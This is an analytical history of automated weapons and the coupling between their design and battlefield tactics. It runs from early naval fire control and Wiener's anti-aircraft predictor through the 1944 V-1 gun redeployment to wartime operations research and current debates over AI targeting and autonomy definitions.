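# Automated weapons and the tactics they are built for: a history from gun directors to AI

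## Why a weapon cannot be automated without deciding how it will be used

In an automated weapon, a machine performs part of an attack that a person would otherwise perform. Examples include the landmine, the mechanical computers that aimed naval guns in the early twentieth century, the missile that homes in on a radar, and the drone of the 2020s that recognises a vehicle through a camera. Building such a weapon involves the engineering problem of making the machine do its part reliably, while using it involves the operational problem of deciding how, where, when and against what to use it to achieve a military aim.

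Designing an automated weapon and deciding how to use it are hard to separate, even though they look like jobs for different people. The automatic part of a weapon works only under certain conditions, and the people fighting on both sides keep changing those conditions, often in response to the weapon itself. The two-way dependence between an automated weapon's design and the way both sides fight is called here "the coupling".

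Tactics is the way a force uses its troops and weapons in a single fight. Strategy is the way it uses fights and forces to reach the aims of a war, or to prevent one. Doctrine is a force's official account of how it intends to fight. It guides purchases as well as training, so it also affects weapon designers. In April 2026, for example, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine's drafters describe present systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and look ahead to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A company that expects future orders to follow this doctrine will design a machine that can initiate actions under human monitoring, rather than one that waits for a human to initiate them.

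### Which steps a machine can take over

In an attack, someone or something first detects an object, then identifies it, decides whether to attack it, aims, strikes, and assesses the result. Soldiers call this the kill chain, and CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, also records the term "detect-to-engage" sequence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) recommends asking about each step separately. It considers a machine that follows a target already picked out by a person much less worrying than one that finds the target and leaves a person to follow it, though each machine does about half the work.

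Aiming was among the first steps to be automated. It is part of fire control, the work of finding a target, calculating where to aim and directing the weapon there. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a postwar US Navy textbook for officers, explains how a mechanical rangekeeper calculated the range to a target. The crew entered the observed range. The device computed how fast the range was changing, multiplied that rate by the time elapsed on a built-in clock, and added the result to the original figure. It repeated this calculation to keep the range current, and extended it slightly to predict the range when the shell would land. Radar later helped with assessment by measuring where shells fell, almost perfectly in range and reasonably well in direction.

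Machines have taken over detection and identification unevenly. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026), but a transmitting radar is about the easiest kind of target to recognise. Software can now recognise soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Lundgren and Wood consider machines generally more reliable at identifying equipment than at judging whether a person is a combatant. In a strike by earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that destroys itself on its target, a person flew the drone most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive.

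A machine can also take over the remaining function, the decision to attack, in the sense that it can apply a test and attack whatever meets it. A landmine does this with a pressure plate. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Russian V2U drone, in use since February 2025, selects and attacks targets without an operator. This account calls for some caution because it comes from Russia's opponent in the war. CNAS states outright that the US military has deployed weapons that combine every function of an engagement.

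A weapon that takes over the decision to attack counts as autonomous. The most cited definition, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), comes from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, which describes a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Governments still disagree on a definition, and Lundgren and Wood find the American one too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that armies have owned for decades. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if a person watches and can stop attacks that the weapon starts.

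These labels depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. Lundgren and Wood prefer to classify a weapon by what it can do when it works properly, so that its category does not change with its user's purpose. Both views have some merit, because the drone's autonomy depends on what its manufacturer made it able to do and on how its owner chooses to use it.

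### The argument for coupling

The first of the argument's three steps is that automation turns a judgement into a rule that somebody has fixed in advance. Before modern fire control, a naval gunner might watch a round shot hung from a spar as a pendulum, and put his match to the gun just before the deck came level. He could also wait for the next roll or decide not to fire. The designer of a rangekeeper, by contrast, judged how the target would move years before the battle, and his judgement applied in every battle where the device was used.

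Software that learns from examples also follows a rule set before the weapon leaves the depot, although training makes that rule harder to read. A weapon could in principle go on learning in the field, but Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could then test it as thoroughly as lawful use requires. Anews (2026) notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

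In the second step, the rule depends on design assumptions, which are things about the target, the setting or the user that must be true for the automatic part of the weapon to work as intended. The Navy openly stated the rangekeeper's assumption that the range keeps changing at a constant rate during the calculation. The Harpy depends on enemy radars transmitting. Software that recognises tanks depends on the tanks looking something like those in its training pictures. A machine needs some assumption to compute anything about the future, so these assumptions are not defects.

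The third step is that tactics affect whether the assumptions hold. The user chooses where and when to fight, and the enemy reacts. Anti-aircraft guns relied on a predictor, a device that computes where a moving target will be when the shell arrives. The fire-control division of the American National Defense Research Committee, a wartime body for weapons research, discussed the enemy's reaction in its preface to Wiener's *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), a report on a statistical predictor that had brought no substantial improvement. The division observed that predictors had customarily assumed that aircraft fly straight. It reasoned that if engineers ever found a deadly enough answer to straight flight, enemy aircraft would have to fly some other way, and the answer would lose much of its importance.

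Just Security describes a modern hypothetical in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, so the formation that a person selected no longer exists. The Pentagon's definitions leave open whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area, but the designer must program some answer. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) raises the same worry about testing, where a component passes its trials in benign conditions and then meets an adversary who is trying to break it.

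### A shell with twenty seconds to fly

In anti-aircraft gunnery, one formula links the automation of the weapon to how it will be used. Shells in the Second World War took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, the historian Peter Galison told Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. A predictor that assumes the aircraft will fly straight and steadily calculates that the gun must aim *v* × *t* ahead of it, where *v* is the aircraft's speed and *t* is the shell's time of flight. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and the shell takes 20 seconds, the gun must aim 2,000 metres ahead.

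Now suppose that the pilot starts a gentle turn at the moment of firing, and that the turn accelerates the aircraft sideways at *a* = 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. When the shell arrives, the aircraft has left the predicted line by

miss = ½ × *a* × *t*² = ½ × 2 × 20² = 400 metres.

Treating the turn as a true circle changes this by only a couple of metres. As a rough rule, Wiener counted a burst within 40 yards (about 37 metres) as a hit and one more than 100 yards away as wasted. The division thought the 100-yard limit too strict, but a burst 400 metres away is wasted by any standard.

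Because the time enters as a square, firing at closer range helps a great deal:

| Time of flight | Distance to aim ahead | Miss if the aircraft turns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2,000 m | 400 m |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 m | 100 m |
| 6 seconds | 600 m | 36 m |

The pilot chooses the acceleration. The time of flight depends partly on how fast the shell leaves the barrel, which the gun's designer determines, and partly on the range at which the battery commander opens fire. A commander who waits for a six-second shot gets within Wiener's 40 yards, but he lets the bomber come much closer and has less time to shoot. The engineer cannot say how good a straight-line predictor is until he knows when the commander will open fire and how the pilot will respond.

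Choosing a different prediction rule changes which manoeuvre is safe. If the predictor assumes that the aircraft will continue its current turn, a pilot who holds the turn is in danger, but one who straightens out as the gun fires ends up 400 metres from the burst, and one who reverses the turn ends up 800 metres from it. Even a slight manoeuvre can defeat a predictor that assumes straight flight. Over 20 seconds, a sideways acceleration of less than 0.2 metres per second squared, produced by a bank of about one degree, carries the aircraft more than 40 yards off the line. Wiener pointed out that even a pilot who tries carefully to fly straight cannot quite manage it in moving air, so the assumption of straight flight was slightly wrong even when the pilot was not evading the guns.

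### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim for coupling is that the engineering problem and the operational problem can never be solved separately. A weaker claim is that solving them separately fails when conditions change.

Naval gunnery is a counterexample to the strong claim that a weapon cannot be automated without deciding how it will be used. A ship's own rolling, pitching and turning used to spoil its aim. Gyroscopes then gave the guns a steady reference for the vertical and for north, and the computer took in the ship's movements continuously. The Navy's training book *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* later described gunfire as "almost independent of ship maneuvers" and "not, as in the past, limited by tactics". The Navy was praising its own equipment, and it qualified the first claim with "almost", but a captain could now turn his ship with far less harm to its gunnery. The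 engineers had not needed to know which way he would turn, because a crew can measure its own ship's motion at every moment. No instrument on board could measure what the enemy captain would do while the shell was in the air, so the rangekeeper still relied on a constant rate for the enemy ship's motion.

The weak claim still holds, but a critic may call it trivial, since every machine or bridge fails outside the conditions its designer had in mind. A weapon designer, unlike a bridge builder, also faces an enemy who looks for the conditions in which the weapon does worst. Galison, in the interview with Najafi, recalls that Wiener distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. Nature is the "Augustinian" devil, which is hard to understand but does not change its rules in order to win. The "Manichean" devil, such as a weapon designer's enemy, bluffs and switches strategy.

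Evasion may do the enemy more harm than good, though. A bomber that weaves all the way to its target will bomb less accurately, and a radar crew that switches off its radar to escape a Harpy can no longer see aircraft. When these drawbacks outweigh the losses that evasion prevents, a design assumption may hold for years, and the designer can work largely alone. When the enemy does evade, the weapon may have been useful without hitting anything. The weak claim is therefore a matter of degree, and how closely a weapon's design is tied to tactics depends on how easily each side can change what it does.

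### Three ways to loosen the tie

Designers can make a weapon less dependent on any one way of fighting, most simply by adding settings that let the user enter current conditions. Later rangekeepers accepted corrections for wind and for variations in the shell's initial speed, and some systems compared the target's actual movement with the computed movement and corrected the firing solution for the difference. Settings handle only variation that someone foresaw, and gunners could not enter a turn the enemy had not yet made.

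Reprogramming goes further, because it replaces the rule itself after the weapon has entered service. The weapon is still tied to a way of fighting, though, and an organisation now has to notice when an assumption fails, write a new rule and test it before the enemy adapts again. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* warns that systems which keep adapting are harder to assure than fixed ones. If a new rule is not enough, a force can change the weapons it buys. The Pentagon wants to speed up that choice through Project Agincourt, its 2026 initiative on military robots. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports on an October letter by two officials, Owen West and Max Strasiser. They wrote that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and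 that commanders in the Pacific and in Europe should each choose their own mix. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

The designer can instead leave the judgement to a person, who may notice that the tanks have scattered. This requires time and a working link to the weapon. A person can do nothing about a shell once the gun has fired, so his judgement goes into choosing when to fire. The revised American targeting doctrine gives the speed of future warfare as a reason why forces may need completely autonomous systems. It is also unclear how much the person really judges. Wood and colleagues report a common objection that software advising commanders worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends.

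Under American policy, the amount of judgement a weapon needs has depended on its use. In the version of its directive that it replaced in 2023, the US Department of Defense allowed weapons under human supervision to select targets, though never people, when defending bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. It also required that if an unmanned vehicle lost its communications, any weapon on board that relied on a person to choose targets must not select any that an authorised operator had not already chosen. That rule is cautious, but designers have to build it in beforehand, and an enemy who can jam the link can choose when it takes effect.

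## Naval and anti-aircraft gunnery, 1900 to 1945

In 1900 British warships practised gunnery at about 1,500 yards, although their guns could throw a shell several miles. As torpedoes gained range, fighting that close became dangerous, and by 1914 navies expected to open fire at 10,000 yards or more. A shell took about 15 seconds to cover that distance, so to aim, a crew had to know the enemy's range and how quickly it was changing. The Royal Navy could choose between two rival sets of instruments for this, one offered by Arthur Pollen, a businessman who ran the Linotype typesetting company, and the other by Frederic Dreyer, a serving gunnery officer.

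### Pollen's clock and Dreyer's table

Gunnery officers used the term "range rate" for the speed at which the distance between two ships changes. If the ships steam side by side at the same speed, the rate stays at zero. On most other courses the rate keeps changing, even when both ships hold their course and speed, because the direction of the line between them changes. Suppose two ships pass in opposite directions at 25 knots each, 10,000 yards apart at their closest point. The range is momentarily steady there, but a crew that assumed it would stay steady would be about 140 yards out a minute later.

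Pollen wanted the crew to measure the enemy's range and bearing at the same time and plot the tracks of both ships. The plot gave the enemy's course and speed. His Argo Clock, a mechanical computer, then worked out how the range and bearing would change if the enemy held that course and speed. A gyroscope corrected the observations for the swinging of the firing ship, and Pollen meant the system to keep working while that ship manoeuvred.

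Dreyer's crew plotted ranges against time on one strip of paper and bearings against time on another. The slope of a line through the range points gave the range rate, which the crew set on a clock that kept a running estimate of the range. They updated the rate with a dumaresq, a small mechanical model of the two ships' motion. The method worked best when the rate changed slowly, as it does when two lines of battleships steam on roughly parallel courses. When the rate changed fast, the crew had more to do. But because the two plots were separate, a bad bearing did not spoil the range plot, and the crew could spot a bad range because it lay off the line.

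The Admiralty bought a few Argo Clocks, broke with Pollen shortly before the First World War, and gave most of its battleships Dreyer tables. In 1925 a royal commission awarded Pollen £30,000 for his contribution to the navy's instruments.

Historians still disagree about whether the Admiralty chose badly. Jon Sumida, in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989), argued that it rejected the better system, partly because of money and partly because it favoured an inventor who was a naval officer. He argued that Dreyer's instruments coped poorly with a fast-changing range, which Pollen's could handle, and that British gunnery at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 suffered as a result. John Brooks, in *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland* (2005), replied that Pollen's plot needed better observations than a ship at sea could supply, that the Dreyer table was adequate, and that the poor shooting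 of some British ships had more to do with their rangefinders, training and handling.

Jutland cannot settle whether the Argo Clock was better than the Dreyer table, because both fleets fired through smoke and mist, each hit with only about 3 percent of its heavy shells, and too few British ships carried the Clock for a fair comparison. Sumida later argued that the Admiralty chose the Dreyer table because of the tactics it had planned. The fleet would close to medium range, fire very fast for a few minutes on a roughly parallel course, and turn away before the enemy's torpedoes arrived. The Dreyer table would have been good enough for this, and the extra capability of Pollen's Clock would have added little. Other historians have questioned whether the fleet ever really adopted such a plan. If it did, the Admiralty was choosing an instrument and a way of fighting together, and the two have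 to be judged together.

Both rival devices, like the later American rangekeeper, relied on the enemy ship holding its course while the shell was in the air. At Jutland, the German battleships escaped the British line by turning away together into the smoke.

### Wiener and Bigelow's statistical predictor

Aircraft made the same problem harder because they moved about ten times as fast as ships and added height to the calculation. In the United States, the fire-control division of the National Defense Research Committee brought together people from the Navy, the Sperry gyroscope company, Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), each group had its own idea of what a control system was. All of them were interested in feedback, in which a machine measures its own error and corrects for it.

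Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, offered his services in September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to predict the path of an aircraft that did not fly straight. An aircraft is heavy, its controls respond with a delay, and its pilot has habits, so even an evasive path has regularities. Wiener treated the pilot and aircraft as a single mechanism. Galison told Najafi that the calculation was the same whether a rocking motion came from the pilot, the aircraft's design or gusts of wind.

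Let *f*(*t*) be the distance by which the aircraft lies to one side of its average course at time *t*. The predictor estimates this distance τ seconds ahead, when the shell arrives, by adding up past values with different weights:

predicted *f*(*t* + τ) = ∫₀^∞ *K*(*s*) *f*(*t* − *s*) d*s*.

The function *K* gives the weight for a reading taken *s* seconds ago. Wiener chose *K* to make the average squared error as small as possible. The best choice depends only on the autocorrelation φ(*s*), which is the average product of two readings taken *s* seconds apart, and it satisfies

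φ(τ + *s*) = ∫₀^∞ *K*(*u*) φ(*s* − *u*) d*u* for every *s* ≥ 0.

The full method also allowed for errors in the tracking data. If an aircraft to the left of its average course tended to still be left of it five seconds later, the predictor relied on that tendency as much as past readings justified.

A simplified example shows the limit of this method. Suppose the aircraft typically strays 100 metres from its average course, and the correlation between two readings falls exponentially with the time between them, to about 37 per cent at 10 seconds. The best possible predictor of this kind then has a typical error of 57 metres for a prediction two seconds ahead, 93 metres for 10 seconds and 99 metres for 20 seconds. The 20-second prediction is hardly better than ignoring the weaving.

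Wiener and Bigelow ran into a limit of this sort. Their device never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, Galison says, though the officials who came to see it found even that uncanny. Data from one pilot did not predict another pilot well, so the device had to start afresh with each aircraft and collect data for some tens of seconds. Its predictions also relied on the assumption that the statistics of the path would stay the same while the shell was in the air, which a pilot would have broken by flying differently once the guns fired.

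On recorded flights, the statistical method did not clearly beat a simpler geometrical method by Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs. The committee therefore had little reason to produce a more complicated machine, and never did.

### The M-9 director

Bell Labs designed the M-9, an electrical director that the US Army adopted in 1942. The British called their version the No. 10 Predictor. Its circuits converted the target's range, bearing and elevation into three coordinates, each represented by a voltage. They measured how fast each coordinate was changing and predicted where the target would be after the shell's time of flight, assuming it flew in a straight line at constant speed. The time of flight depends on where the shell meets the target, so the circuits adjusted the time and the meeting point together until the two were consistent.

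The main difficulty for the M-9's designers was jitter in the tracking data. If jitter throws off the estimated speed by 5 metres per second, a shell with a ten-second flight bursts 50 metres from the target. Averaging the speed over several seconds reduces the jitter but makes the director slower to respond to a real turn. The M-9 did not learn a pilot's habits, but a designer who expects steady targets can average for longer and shoot more accurately at them.

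Wiener had tried to do without the assumption of straight flight, whereas Bell Labs kept it and made the calculation fast and precise. The M-9's accuracy therefore depended on how steadily its target flew. Bombers flew level and fairly steadily while aiming their bombs, and in the summer of 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, which could not manoeuvre at all.

### Flying bombs against the guns on the North Downs

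The V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless jet aircraft. An automatic control mechanism turned it onto a preset course just after launch and then held it there. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defence of Great Britain, began planning against it in December 1943 without knowing how fast or how high it would fly. According to Hill (1948), in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*, the Air Ministry first told him to expect an average speed of 400 miles an hour at 7,500 feet, and later lowered its estimates to 330 miles an hour and 6,000 feet.

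Hill and General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, planned three layers of defence for London. Fighters would patrol over the Channel and the coast. A belt of guns would stand behind them on the North Downs, the hills south of the city, and a barrage of balloons trailing steel cables would float behind the guns. Hill and Pile expected the Germans to jam their radar, so they put the heavy guns in folds and hollows of the hills. Hill also warned that bombs flying at 2,000 to 3,000 feet would be very awkward targets, because they would be too high for the light guns and too low for the mobile heavy guns, which their crews could not turn smoothly enough.

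The first flying bombs came on 13 June 1944, a week after the Normandy landings, and the main attack began two days later. They flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, apparently by accident. The Germans had wanted them to fly higher, probably to escape the light guns, but found it impracticable. A bomb passing directly overhead at 340 miles an hour crosses a gunner's view at up to 11 degrees a second at 2,500 feet, compared with about 5 degrees a second at 6,000 feet. The crews did not have enough time to work their instruments and then turn the mobile guns by hand.

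The bomb flew more slowly than its designers had intended. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter in Basil Collier's British official history, reports a German expert's claim that engineers could have fixed the fault, but that the high command thought a slower bomb would tempt the British to divert guns and fighters from Normandy. The claim is doubtful because, according to the chapter, the German general in charge of the campaign would probably have welcomed a faster bomb.

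About 100 bombs a day came over at first. Fighters brought down about 30 per cent, guns and balloons together only 8 to 10 per cent, and about half of those that crossed the coast reached Greater London. By Hill's figures for the first five weeks, the guns alone brought down 9 per cent of all the bombs reported. This was a poor result against a target that, in Hill's words, "could not dodge".

Some of the trouble came from a precaution against German jamming. The gunners' radar sets had been placed in hollows to shield them from it, and they were still there when the campaign began, although Allied bombing had already wrecked the jamming stations. Echoes from the surrounding hills confused the sets, and Pile moved them to higher ground. The balloons had a device that cut the cable loose when an aircraft struck it and opened parachutes to drag the aircraft down, but it was not designed for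 anything much faster than 300 miles an hour. Hill left the device off for the first few days and then decided that an imperfect one was better than none.

The gunners also had to share the sky with the fighters. In very good weather the gunners held their fire, and in bad weather the fighters stayed away. In weather between these extremes, a fighter could enter the gun belt only while chasing a bomb, and the gunners then had to stop shooting. A fighter crossed six miles in a minute, so pilots strayed into the belt without realising it, and gunners fired on pilots who were allowed to be there. Hill, who flew against the bombs himself, sensed growing distrust between pilots and gunners and expected it to prevent any further improvement.

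### The move to the coast

On 10 July Hill decided to keep fighters out of the gun belt altogether. Pile suggested moving the guns that remained on the coast back into the belt, so that gunners and pilots would each have a clear area. Hill asked one of his staff, Air Commodore Geoffrey Ambler, to explain the change to the pilots. While writing the explanation, Ambler concluded that all the guns should move to the coast instead. There the crews would have a clear view, echoes would interfere less with the radar sets, and most of the bombs they hit would fall into the sea.

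The coast also suited a new American device, the proximity fuze. Crews set an ordinary anti-aircraft shell to burst after a time based on the predictor's estimate. Pile's despatch in The Gazette records that an automatic fuze-setter, introduced in 1943, raised the rate of fire by more than 250 per cent on guns fitted with its later models. The proximity fuze needed no setting. It contained a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and it burst the shell when it sensed an object close by. Hill could not use it inland because it could not distinguish a bomb from a house or a friendly aircraft, and a shell that missed and failed to destroy itself could land on a village. Over the sea, with the fighters out of the way, a low-flying object near the shell was almost certainly a flying bomb.

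On 13 July, Ambler and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt put the case to Hill, who ordered the move that evening. Hill's immediate superior, Air Chief Marshal Leigh-Mallory, asked whether Hill could try the idea on a small stretch of coast first. Hill answered that half-measures would be worse than useless. Crews were already building permanent gun platforms on the Downs, and within another week the guns would have been too firmly established to move. By dawn on 17 July all the heavy guns were in action on the coast, and the light guns followed two days later. The operation moved 23,000 men and women. The gunners now had their own strip, from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland.

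People later argued over whose idea this was. Pile credited Lieutenant Colonel Radcliffe, a member of his own staff. Duncan Sandys, the minister who chaired the government's committee on the flying bomb, claimed that he and Pile had pressed a reluctant Hill to act. Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, checked these claims against the archives and found that the documents support Hill and Ambler. He also found that a committee on radar had discussed using the proximity fuze on the coast as early as 20 June, and that Radcliffe had agreed eight days later to consider how best to use the fuze and the new radar. Some people were therefore already considering the fuze and the position of the guns together, but Alexander found no record that Pile's command ever asked Hill to move the guns.

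In the first six days after the guns moved, 204 of 473 bombs reached Greater London, which was worse than in the last week of the old arrangement. The gun belt now cut across the middle of the area the fighters patrolled, and they shot down fewer bombs. But the guns improved each week. They brought down 17 per cent of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week, then 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 per cent. On 28 August only four of 97 bombs reached London. A few days later, Allied armies in France overran the launching sites and ended the main attack.

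Hill's totals for the whole campaign show the shift from fighters to guns:

| Period | Bombs reported | Shot down by fighters | Shot down by guns | Guns' share of bombs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 924 | 261 | 9% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 847 | 1,198 | 32% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 71 | 331 | 52% |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 4 | 87 | 70% |

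These shares are lower than those in the weekly series because they are percentages of all the bombs the defences reported, including those that fighters shot down before the guns could fire. On 28 August, for example, fighters destroyed 13 bombs over the sea and guns destroyed 65. The guns therefore destroyed 67 per cent of the 97 bombs reported, but 77 per cent of the 84 that the fighters had left. The 10 per cent often given for the guns before the move is a share of all bombs observed, according to the notes for Sandys's press conference in September 1944. The rise from 10 to 17 per cent may therefore be partly due to a change in how the bombs were counted.

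### Why the guns improved

The improvement came even though the attack was nearly as heavy as before. The defences plotted 2,667 flying bombs between 15 July and 15 August, only 267 fewer than in the first month. Allied air forces had dropped tens of thousands of tons of bombs on launching sites, depots and factories, but *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the American official air history, finds that the bombing barely slowed the firing.

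The bomb's inability to dodge probably explains how the guns could reach 74 per cent at all, but it does not explain the rise, since the bombs had flown just as straight in June, when the guns missed nearly all of them. Hill gives the bomb's speed as about 340 miles an hour at the English coast and 400 over London. If it accelerated evenly over about eight minutes, then after a shell's ten-second flight it would have been only two or three metres from where the M-9 predicted by assuming constant speed. Few human pilots would have flown so steadily. Pile's despatch in The London Gazette (1947) describes earlier German raiders who came in below 100 feet to hide from radar, flew up undefended valleys and hedge-hopped along the coast.

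The remaining explanations are the new position, the new equipment and the crews' growing skill. If *N* shells are fired at a bomb and each has a small, independent chance *p* of destroying it, the share of bombs destroyed is about 1 − e^(−*pN*). The effective fire on each bomb, *pN*, therefore grew about sevenfold, from 0.19 in the first week on the coast, when 17 per cent of bombs were destroyed, to 1.35 in the last, when 74 per cent were. The guns had already moved before this growth began, so a better view and a clear zone cannot account for most of it unless the crews took weeks to exploit them.

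Several other things changed during those weeks. The American SCR-584 radar, which could follow a target automatically, had begun to arrive at the end of June along with the new electrical predictors, but crews needed training before they could use them in large numbers. Pile was also replacing the hand-turned mobile guns with static guns, which electric motors could turn faster. Static guns normally needed concrete foundations, so his engineers devised a portable platform. He had 32 static guns in place in the middle of July and 379 a month later, and he was using more proximity fuzes. The crews no longer had to stand idle whenever a fighter was nearby, and they could train between attacks.

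Alexander cites a wartime estimate that the proximity fuze alone made a shell seven times as lethal to a V-1 as the older time fuze. Taken literally, this would explain the whole sevenfold rise without any contribution from the radar, the predictors, the static guns or practice, even though some crews may already have been using the new fuze in the first week. The static guns eventually needed 100 to 150 rounds to destroy a bomb, down from 600 with the older fuzes and radar. That four- to sixfold gain per shell combines the effects of the fuze, the radar and everything else that made shooting more accurate. It does not count the additional shells that the faster guns could fire at each bomb.

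*The Flying Bomb* calls the redeployment the largest single contribution to the victory, and lists the new radar sets and predictors and the skill of their users as other important factors. But it also says that the move helped above all by allowing the guns to use the proximity fuze, so it credits the redeployment with some of the fuze's effect. This is reasonable for judging what Hill should have done in July 1944, because guns left on the Downs would have had to do without the fuze. It is less helpful for deciding whether to invest more in better guns or better positions in the future.

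The published totals cannot separate the effects of the new fuzes, the new radar and the guns' position, because nobody kept a comparable group of batteries on the Downs with the new radar or put one on the coast with the old fuzes. Leigh-Mallory's proposed trial on a short stretch of coast might have provided a rough comparison, but Hill had good reasons to refuse it, since people were dying every day and the guns would soon be immovable. A record of each battery's fuzes, radar, gun type and weeks of practice could narrow the range of answers. It still might not separate the effect of the fuze from that of the position, because the defenders could use the fuze freely only on the coast.

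The guns' results also improved more than London's protection did. The share of reported bombs that all the defences together brought down rose from 42 to 59 per cent after the move, while the fighters' share fell from 32 to about 22 per cent. The fighters' share fell partly because the gun belt got in their way and partly, no doubt, because the guns were now destroying bombs that fighters would otherwise have caught inland.

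### Bombs launched from aircraft

Flying bombs could not change course in flight, and most were launched from ramps in France, so a fixed belt of guns along one stretch of coast could meet most of the attack. But the Germans could move the launch point, and from early July 1944 they also launched some bombs at night from Heinkel bombers based in Holland. By mid-August Hill and Pile had placed guns around the Thames Estuary to meet them. The Germans lost the French ramps at the start of September. From the middle of that month the Heinkels flew from Germany and released their bombs well out over the North Sea, so Hill and Pile had to extend the line of guns up the coast to Great Yarmouth.

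The guns still did well there, although conditions were worse. Many bombs now approached at about 1,000 feet, and gunners often had to hold their fire because British bombers were flying home over their positions. Even so, between September and January the guns brought down 321 of the 576 bombs that got past the fighters and the Royal Navy and approached the coast.

On 24 December about 50 Heinkels went round the northern end of the defences and launched their bombs towards Manchester. Thirty bombs crossed the coast, and the defences destroyed none of them. Only one reached the city, but the attack killed 37 people. Hill believed that a series of such attacks from new directions would certainly have had some success, because he could not put guns along the whole east coast. The Germans never tried another attack of this kind. Their launching unit was short of fuel and had been losing aircraft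 all autumn, and it stopped flying three weeks later.

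## Wartime research on weapons in use, 1940 to 1946

When the V-1 campaign raised the question of what had made the guns more effective, scientists in Britain and the United States had already been studying such questions for several years. Their work grew out of radar. According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, researchers at the fighter station at Biggin Hill experimented from late 1936 with directing fighters onto bombers, using simulated data because operational radar was not yet available. The term "operational research" first appeared in a report from the radar station at Bawdsey.

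In August 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former naval officer, became scientific adviser to Anti-Aircraft Command, whose batteries were receiving radar sets directly from the laboratory. He recruited physicists, physiologists, an astronomer and a mathematician to work out how crews should use the radar, guns and predictors together. They tracked "rounds per bird", the number of shells fired for each aircraft shot down, which fell from about 20,000 at the start of the Blitz to about 4,000 the following summer. In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines (U-boats). A year later the US Navy asked for a similar group, which the MIT physicist Philip Morse started with seven people.

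*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes what this group did and defines operations research as a scientific method of giving the people in charge of an operation a quantitative basis for their decisions. Unlike an engineer, who advises those who build equipment, an operations researcher advises those who use it. The researcher should not make the decision, but he has to work closely with the commander who does. Otherwise he will not know which questions matter, and nobody will act on his answers.

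### Choosing what to count

Early in the war, the British put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The guns were expensive and other units needed them, and the ships' gunners shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. Officials argued for nearly a year about whether to continue. Analysts then compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that did not, and found that gunfire made the bombing much less accurate. Morse and Kimball conclude that the guns cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half. The guns were meant to protect ships, so the number of aircraft shot down was the wrong measure of their value.

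Combat records could also expose a mistaken design assumption. The American Mark 18 electric torpedo left no wake, so its designers expected the target to get no warning and the escorts to have no track to follow back to the submarine. But it ran at 29 knots, while the steam torpedoes already in service ran at 46. After some months, analysts compared attacks by submarines under a single command. In attacks on merchant convoys, Japanese escorts counter-attacked as often and as accurately whichever torpedo the submarine had fired. The Mark 18 also hit less often. Morse and Kimball report an estimate that Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships in 1944 if American submarines had carried only the Mark 18 than if they had carried only steam torpedoes. But the Mark 18 did somewhat better against large warships, and the analysts recommended keeping it for those targets.

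### The depth-charge study

An air-dropped depth charge has a very simple automatic part, a fuze that fires at a preset depth. Crews could not change the setting just before an attack, so they had to use the same one against every submarine they met.

Some squadrons set their depth charges to explode at 150 feet, presumably because they expected the submarine to have dived. Morse and Kimball call this absurd. A crew could not see a submarine at that depth, and a charge exploding there would only shake one near the surface. Coastal Command then compromised on 50 feet, and the argument continued for a year.

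The analysts used attack reports to find where the submarine was when the crew dropped its depth charges. It was on the surface in 40 per cent of cases and still partly visible in another 10 per cent. Blackett's team put the lethal radius of a charge at about 20 feet, according to the Naval Submarine League. A typical U-boat on the surface extended about 15 feet below the waterline, so a charge set for 50 feet exploded about 35 feet beneath it, too far away to destroy it, while one set for 25 feet exploded about 10 feet beneath it.

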